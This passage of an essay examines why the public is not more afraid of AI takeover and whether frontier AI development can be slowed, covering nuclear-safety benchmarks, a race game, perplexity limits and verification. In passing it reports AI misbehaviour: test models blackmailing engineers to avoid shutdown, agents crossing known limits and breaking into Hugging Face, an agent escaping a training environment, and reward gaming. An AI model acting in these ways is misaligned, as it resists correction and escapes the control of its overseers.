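Hinton is not alone in taking the possibility of conscious AI seriously. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) mentions that Chalmers argued in 2023 for roughly 25 per cent confidence in conscious AI within a decade. But Hinton goes much further, saying that AI is already conscious.

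### Fear without machine feelings

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks the case for fear doesn't depend on whether AI systems are truly self-aware. Listeners asked him about this after a speech in Berkeley, and in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) he answers that it is "not load-bearing at all". A model that seems to know it is being tested may be self-aware or may be acting like a person. Either way, something complicated is happening that its makers can't fully explain or predict, and he finds that frightening enough.

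This is a better foundation than Hinton's, since researchers can check how predictable a model is but have no accepted test for whether it feels anything. Carlsmith's argument likewise requires only that the system behave as if it planned. But unpredictability alone doesn't justify Clark's fear, because the weather is complicated and hard to predict, and it isn't trying to get anything. He also needs evidence about goals, and he gives some, including the boat that went round in circles for points.

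People might not be more afraid if Hinton convinced them that chatbots have feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, warns that users may give such systems too much authority, affection or moral standing. Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may trust it more, or object to switching it off.

Clark attributes the lack of fear to people not wanting to look. He compares us to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when we turn on the light, we find "true creatures" instead of the child's pile of clothes on a chair. He says that many people "desperately want to believe" in the pile of clothes, and that some are spending a lot of money to persuade everyone else.

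Clark gives no data about what people want to believe. He also assumes in his story that the creature is real, though a child who turns on the light should be open to finding either clothes or a creature. He warns that we are "guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real", but people can also lose something by fleeing a danger that doesn't exist. Later in the same speech he says that "people know what's going on" and that experts should listen to them more, which fits the polls better.

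### A yardstick from nuclear power

A small chance of a huge disaster can deserve more attention than a probable nuisance. The philosopher Price (2023) makes this a safety rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

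Nuclear power offers a more exact comparison. The American regulator uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent over the next 20 years, the lower end of Hinton's guess about a takeover. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance p has to satisfy

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.9

which gives a p of about 0.5 per cent, or roughly fifty times the benchmark.

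The benchmark is less strict than it sounds. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) describes the regulator's safety goals as something to strive for, not limits. The benchmark also applies to each reactor separately. The United States has more than 90 reactors, and if all of them only just met it, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 0.9 per cent a year, which is higher than the figure for AI.

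But core damage is far less severe than human extinction. Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and the accident killed nobody directly. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, cites a study of one plant in which even the most serious plausible release would carry about a 1.5 in a million risk of early death.

It makes more sense to compare the chances of dying. The regulator's goal is for reactor accidents to raise a nearby resident's risk of sudden death in an accident by no more than a thousandth. Accidents kill roughly one American in 2,000 each year, so the goal comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. The table compares both benchmarks with two estimates of the risk from AI. For the second row, we have to assume that the catastrophe kills everyone, though a takeover might not.

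| Yearly yardstick | If AI risk is 10% over 20 years | If AI risk is 0.4% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage at one reactor, 1 in 10,000 | about 50 times as high | about half as high |
| Death of a nearby resident, about 1 in 2 million | about 10,000 times as high | about 100 times as high |

The 0.4 per cent is the superforecasters' median for extinction from 2022, spread over 78 years. The comparison with core damage therefore depends on whose number we use, while the comparison with deaths comes out the same way with either. If the superforecasters are right, the risk of death from AI is still far above the regulator's target for people living near a nuclear plant.

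The AI estimates are still guesses, whereas engineers calculate the risk from reactors using long records of failing pumps, valves and power supplies. The risk from AI is also unlikely to be the same every year. If it exists, it is probably very low today and will rise as the systems become more capable.

Price considers the objection that his rule would forbid almost anything, since anyone could block a project by describing a terrible enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny, and that risk managers often have to use experts' rough judgements. His reply holds even if the probability is 0.4 per cent. However, his rule is only that we shouldn't ignore a danger. It doesn't settle what we should do about it, and it applies equally to any disaster that might follow from slowing AI down.

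### Why a large danger might leave people cold

People judge dangers partly by what they remember, and there has been no AI takeover to remember. The history of nuclear safety supports this explanation. Travers traces the regulator's safety goals to the commission that investigated Three Mile Island. Even specialists who understood the hazard well did not write down how safe was safe enough until a core had melted. The July break-in gave the public a precedent of sorts, but the share of Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem hardly changed, perhaps because the break-in hurt nobody or because few people heard the details.

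Another possibility is that people don't register the difference between a large harm and a total one. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides some support for this. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate how significant various effects of AI would be if they happened, on a scale from 1 to 10. On average, people rated existential risks about as highly as immediate ones such as bias and misinformation. But the scale partly explains the similar ratings, because someone who gave misinformation an 8 could rate extinction only two points higher.

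The same people thought existential risks were much less likely than immediate ones, and most experts would agree with them. A person who worries little because a danger seems improbable may simply think it less likely than Hinton does.

Familiarity might also reduce fear, because a program that helps with homework and recipes hardly looks like a threat. Pew's figures partly fit this, since overall concern levelled off once ChatGPT was no longer new. But of the three explanations, this one has the clearest evidence against it, because concern has risen sharply among young adults, most of whom use chatbots.

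### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked on pretraining during his three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

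Coxon's explanation for the lack of public fear is that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the public has been getting a milder version of what insiders think.

Outsiders can't check private conversations, but some of Coxon's colleagues backed him openly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the company's head, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind soon endorsed it.

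Coxon's posts are evidence of what the people building AI believe, but they contain no new evidence about what AI will do. He described those people as divided, writing that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them but felt trapped in a race. His posts should probably make an outsider take the danger only a little more seriously, because estimates from inside these companies were already public.

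The effect on the companies' leaders was much larger than any effect on the public that shows up in Gallup's monthly question.

### Is the fear a sales pitch?

The science writer Philip Ball drew a different lesson from Coxon's fame. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, he argues that the AI industry has imposed this story on everyone else. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that saying a product might destroy the world makes it seem very powerful. He is dismayed that journalists asked so little about where the claims came from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a chance of extinction above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow".

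Ball is right that building a system doesn't make anyone an authority on the future of humanity. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* makes a similar complaint about Hinton's Nobel speech, in which he warned of digital beings that might take control. The essay supports Hinton's distrust of the companies but not his further claim that machines might take over. Hinton added on the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Anyone frightened by the number should have given that admission equal weight.

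However, the dates make Ball's argument a weak explanation of where the fear comes from. Turing and Good described machines taking control decades before there were AI products to sell. Omohundro and Bostrom had no AI product to promote, and Hinton left Google before he began his warnings. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book to show that Coxon was saying nothing new.

The claim that fear brings in money is also hard to support. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was also spreading, but that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns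 on this risk, so the paper is not a neutral source, but its point about ChatGPT is a good one.

The companies may still have selfish reasons for their warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and a rule that slows everybody down can benefit whoever is ahead. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) conclude in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* that the bosses may be trying to fool us and that AI may kill us anyway. A self-interested warning is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

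### Is the danger exaggerated?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued for years that the fear of a takeover is overblown. In his view, language models lack the understanding of the physical world that even a cat has, and intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values.

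LeCun may be right about language models, but that would only make the danger more distant, since he and others are trying to build systems that do understand the physical world. His point about domination is a better reply to films about evil robots than to Hinton, who argues that AI could seek control as a means to other ends. Digital Watch reports that Hinton answers LeCun by citing models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because researchers wrote the fictional scenarios so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid shutdown.

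Mitchell's point is harder to assess. Models understand our values and often act on them, and Thorstad expects this to improve. But in the July transcripts, agents recognised a limit and crossed it. We can't infer from either observation what a much more capable system would do, so her own confidence can fairly be called "speculative" too.

Others think people would step in. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI. In July, hundreds of AI agents that were not hiding from people worked together for days before anyone stopped them.

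### Does it distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday because AI already poses risks today. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called the talk of extinction a diversion by people who are themselves investing in AI. A British House of Lords committee took a milder position in 2024. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites the committee's view that fears for human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although the committee also thought that catastrophe couldn't be ruled out.

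Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this happens to individual readers in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks.

The frightening news raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, and every group remained more concerned about those than about existential harms.

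One result did suggest that news about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read such news rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In the first, such news made people more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm.

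These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. They can't settle the version that Gebru and *Nature* care about most, because a reader can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Reading five headlines is also very different from seeing years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats the effect on funding and regulators as an open question.

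Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They also point to President Biden's order on AI (since revoked by his successor), which dealt with bias and fraud as well as larger dangers. Talk of extinction evidently did not crowd out all action on present harms. But these examples don't show how much more governments might have done about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, and nobody has found a way to measure that.

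Some measures would help with both bias and the risk of AI seeking power. A regulator that can inspect a company's models and demand records of incidents can look for bias as well as for escaped agents. Research funders are more likely to have to choose between the two problems, since removing prejudice from training data does little to stop an agent from seeking power.

### Fear, attention and belief

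Hinton asks why people aren't more scared, but fear is only one way to respond to a danger. An airline passenger may be afraid while believing that flying is safe, and that fear does nothing to keep the aircraft in the air. The pilot does that by knowing what can go wrong and watching closely for engine trouble, and may feel perfectly calm while doing so.

Fear can lead to better decisions when it draws attention to a neglected problem, as it did for the American nuclear regulator after Three Mile Island. It can also lead to worse ones, because people who are only frightened are unlikely to consider the alternatives. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed reactors and burned more coal than it otherwise would have, although coal kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. The American safety goals guard against this mistake by setting a standard that nuclear power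 be no more dangerous than other ways of generating electricity.

Clark expects a crisis to give politicians "air cover for more ambitious things", and wants the public's worries to shape policy before that happens. He says people who worry about jobs should force companies to publish economic data, and people who worry about misaligned AI should force them to publish what they know about it. This information would be useful even if the worries prove groundless. But if companies publish information only about dangers people already worry about, a danger that few people think of will get little scrutiny. Fortune reports that Hinton wants public pressure because companies are lobbying for even less regulation.

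The public's beliefs about the risk are not obviously wrong. Most Americans accept that losing control of AI is a serious risk, and, like most researchers, they think it less likely than more ordinary harms. There is no good evidence that feeling more dread would lead them to make better choices. But if the risk is even close to the superforecasters' estimate, the public gives it too little attention.

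Low public attention would matter less if somebody else were reliably paying attention. Few voters would call aircraft maintenance the country's most important problem, and they don't need to, because inspectors check the aircraft. Price wrote in 2023 that no institutions had the authority to do this for AI, and that the responsibility therefore fell on everyone who could influence the debate. Governments have since set up bodies to test AI models, but few of the experts questioned by the Council on Foreign Relations expect institutions to keep up.

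## Can AI development be slowed?

Institutions could keep up with AI more easily if it advanced more slowly. Many people who build AI now say they may want to slow down, but hardly any want their own company to do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explained in July 2026 that everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but one that slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. People in the field now use "pacing" to mean deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances, by agreement or by law.

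### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or slow down. The numbers are invented and stand for how good each outcome is for the developer.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6 each | A 0, B 10 |
| A races | A 10, B 0 | 4 each |

If B slows down, A gets 10 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 each, although they would each get 6 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AI.

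Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a probability p of a disaster that reduces each developer's payoff by L. If B slows down, A can expect 10 − pL from racing and 6 from slowing down, so slowing down is better once pL exceeds 4. But if B races, A faces the same risk either way. It can expect 4 − pL from racing and −pL from slowing down, so racing is still better by 4.

With pL above 4, then, each developer wants to slow down if the other will and to race if the other won't. How confident does A have to be? Let q be the probability that B slows down. By slowing down, A gains pL − 4 with probability q and loses 4 with probability 1 − q, so it should slow down if

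q × pL > 4

The table shows what this means when L is 100.

| Chance of disaster (p) | A should slow down if the chance that B will is above |
|---|---|
| 2% | A should always race |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% |

A developer that accepts Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent needs only modest trust in its rival to hold back, while one that accepts the superforecasters' 0.4 per cent should race unless L is above 1,000. Each also has to consider what the other believes. If B puts the chance at 2 per cent, B will race, and A then does better by racing too, however much it fears the outcome. Convincing only the more cautious developer therefore does not prevent a race.

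Inspection can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose both developers have agreed to slow down, and inspectors catch a developer who cheats with probability d, early enough for the other to join the race. A cheat who is caught gets 4 instead of 10, so cheating is worth 10 − 6d on average, before subtracting the expected loss from disaster, pL. Even if there is no danger, cheating is worse than keeping the agreement once d is above two thirds. If pL is 1, inspectors need to catch only half the cheats.

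The model leaves out several features of real AI development. If A has five rivals and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent. Real developers can also choose any speed, and a leader can give up part of its lead and still be ahead. Developers face the choice again every few months, so one of them can start slowly and speed up only if a rival does. The model also treats slowing down as perfectly safe, but a slow developer can still build something dangerous if it wastes the extra time.

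It also leaves out nearly everyone who would be harmed. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so a disaster that kills a million people may cost its owners no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. L is therefore much smaller for the companies than for the public, so both may have good reason to race when almost everyone else would want them to slow down. A law could correct this, but a voluntary agreement between the companies would not.

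### Profit, weapons and China

Hinton has long thought a slowdown sensible but unlikely. In May 2023 he said that it might be wise to stop developing AI but naive to expect anyone to stop, because China would carry on if the United States stopped, and governments would want AI for weapons in any case.

Far more money is also at stake now than then. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth is in those shares. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

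However, a slower pace need not ruin investors. If METR's time horizons grew at half their present speed, they would still triple every year, roughly matching their average growth between 2019 and the start of 2026, when investors readily funded AI. Companies have also shown that they will make some sacrifices. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, and it says it did so "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). This is some evidence that a company can slow down alone, but only briefly and just after an alarming incident.

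The military argument is harder to answer. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compares the race to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. One reply is that a weapon its owner can't control is not worth having. That won't persuade a general who thinks control can be dealt with later, so this argument too depends a good deal on beliefs about p.

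AI companies' most common objection to slowing down is rivalry with China. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants to slow the pace while continuing to limit chip exports to China. If the best Chinese models are six months behind, American developers could delay their work by almost six months without being overtaken. Their lead might shrink by less than the delay, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from if American progress slowed.

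The United States can slow down alone for a while, but only until its lead runs out. That may happen sooner than planned, because Chinese companies release many of their models with open weights, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement. A disaster would hurt China as much as the United States, but this gives China a reason to agree only if its leaders think a disaster is likely enough.

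### From a pause to pacing

The first well-known attempt to slow AI development was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked all developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading company stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. Hinton did not sign because he expected Chinese developers to continue and thought it would be very hard to verify who had stopped. The letter gave developers no reason to think that the others would stop.

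Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives another reason why the idea of a pause "made little sense" at the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using a pause to study their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This view is convenient for his company, which was then trying to catch up with OpenAI. Still, he is right that there is more to study now, including the motives of agent swarms, which did not exist in 2023.

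In October 2025, the same institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with strong public support and scientific agreement on safety. This time Hinton signed, as did Bengio. The demand was narrower than in 2023 because it would leave today's AI alone, but stronger because the ban had no end date. No government has adopted the ban.

In 2026, calls to slow AI development also came from inside the AI companies. In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of competing companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures,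 and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The statement's signatories warn of a "real risk" that AI development could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They ask only that the American government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down now or say how fast would be too fast. Peter Wildeford told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one.

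This helps explain why people who disagree about the danger could all sign. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote of "a thousand beautiful futures" and promised to fight any permanent pause, while another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban. By the evening of publication, only 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Mowshowitz points out that senior people were much more likely to sign than staff overall, and that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was notably absent.

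Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the statement is too soft. He says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. He also doubts that the "security measures" the statement mentions could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz shares some of these complaints but defends the vagueness, arguing that a blunter text would have had fewer signatures. The signatures matter in the game because each company can learn from them that people at its rivals are worried too, although it still can't tell what those rivals will do.

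Two essays in September went further. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that most of the effort should go into getting through the next few years safely, whatever AI may bring in the long run. He worried that a few people with a large computer could soon do what used to take thousands of experts, and that unchecked progress could leave people behind. Amodei then went beyond the July statement, which had asked only for the option to slow down, and wrote that companies must now actually make their models more capable at a slower rate. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was as badly aligned as the one in July could take over the entire internet.

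Amodei proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but objects to letting whoever appears to be winning decide how to end it. Some people inside the companies share his objection. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, thinks that democratic processes should set the pace rather than individual companies, and that this is impossible unless the public knows what the companies are doing.

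### What should a limit measure?

An agreement to slow AI development needs a way to measure each developer's progress. In November, Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, taken before reinforcement learning. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

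A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, developed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, and the first should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin notes that they don't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without a way to check compliance, the proposal has the same weakness as the 2023 letter.

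Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that perplexity is an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He finds it much less suitable as the basis for a limit, because developers could manipulate it and because it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so the limit would push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

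A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, can miss large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining results, but o3 scored 149 on a general index of capability and GPT-4o only 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built most of what OpenAI sold until the end of 2025. These comparisons are rough because the models divide text into pieces differently, which affects perplexity.

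In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a developer could cheat such a limit. Perplexity depends on the probability that a model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next. A model that can never produce the letter Z gives some real words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it may be extremely capable.

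Anyone would notice that trick, but a developer could do something similar on a smaller scale. Suppose a developer trains a model with a perplexity of 2 to give one word in every hundred only a one-in-a-million chance. The model's perplexity would rise to about 2.28, which would hide about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate of improvement. Larsen and colleagues therefore think that auditors would have to read the training programs and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

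Unused discoveries would also accumulate during a limit. Suppose a developer normally advances by one step a month, and half of that comes from better training methods. If a limit holds it back for six months while its researchers keep working, they will find enough new methods for it to advance three steps at once when the limit ends. The limit will then have delayed the developer by three months instead of six, and the sudden jump may be harder to handle than steady progress. Someone could also steal the new methods before the limit ends.

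Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because they think the delay is worth having unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good. Governments might also avoid that jump by lifting the limit gradually or not at all. They would prefer the proposal to restrict research on new training methods too, because they suspect that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone. In that case, a perplexity limit would not prevent recursive self-improvement, so it could be useful as part of an agreement but inadequate by itself.

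Other measures track how developers work rather than how good their models are. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica also thinks how much work AI does and how well it is monitored deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. These measures relate more directly to the danger, but outsiders can't obtain any of them without the company's help.

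### Checking that everyone has slowed down

Researchers at MIRI have drafted the most detailed plan for checking compliance without relying on that help. In November 2025 they published a full draft of an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until it can be done safely.

Ideas and software are easy to hide, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Governments could count these chips as they leave the few factories that make them, and require owners to keep them in registered data centres. The draft would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip from 2022, and would forbid anyone to use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so 16 of them would need about two years at full speed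 to reach the limit.

That limit is roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed in 2023. The agreement would therefore halt frontier development for now, which is much more than Amodei or Altman are asking for. But a milder agreement could use the same method with a higher limit.

Inspectors would have to check what chips are used for as well as count them, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. They could, for instance, measure the traffic between chips, or repeat a sample of the recorded work on a trusted machine. A secret data centre would be easier to detect. One with 100,000 H100s would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can see its power lines and cooling equipment.

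Better methods make any limit on computing power weaker over time. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year, after three years a developer can do within the limit what used to take eight times the limit. The draft therefore also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence, but this ban is much harder to check. Satellites can't detect a few people working at a whiteboard, so governments would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

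The MIRI researchers concede that the agreement has serious drawbacks. The world would forgo some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspectors might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The agreement could also open some paths to authoritarian rule, they admit, though they think fewer than the present course does. They argue that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. This argument is convincing if one puts the chance of extinction as high as they do, but much less so if one accepts the superforecasters' lower estimate.

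Arms control shows that governments can limit how much inspections reveal. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Data centre inspectors would need a similar way to confirm how much training a chip has done without seeing the model. Researchers have proposed ways to do this, but nobody has used them on the scale of a national AI industry.

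Amodei's embedded evaluators are a cheaper substitute. They can see what a company trains, how well it monitors its agents and whether it keeps its promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. METR's staff began this work at Anthropic in October. But the evaluators depend on the company's cooperation, and Anthropic has already redacted much of the evidence behind one of METR's reports. Chinese developers are unlikely to admit an American non-profit on the same terms. Embedded evaluators could support an agreement among American companies well before anyone could verify one with China.

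### Laws and talks in December 2026

American antitrust law may forbid the companies to make such an agreement themselves. It generally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact to delay better models could look like such a restriction. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

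The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. A law that limited every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu, it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The accord leaves the companies to police themselves, though it mentions possible future laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success, while Amodei called it only "a start".

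Yet the same government has already shown that it can delay a model within days. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks, and it later held back the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Nolan describes. It had few clear rules for either decision. Delaying a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one, which is the use that worries people who fear recursive self-improvement.

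Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
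- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei now wants. In his November essay, he asks for laws on risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, and for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But most of the draft act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in that time.

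Some states have acted sooner. The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that the recent misbehaviour of AI agents "should serve as a warning shot to us all". California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Nor could any state do much about a race between countries.

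The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and according to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

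The public accounts of these talks mention no limit on training and no inspections, so neither side yet has a reliable way of knowing whether the other has slowed down. The channel for incidents could still help. If each government learns of the other's accidents, their estimates of the danger may move closer together. This matters because in the race game, neither side has a reason to slow down until both think the danger is large enough.

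## Can AI be steered instead?

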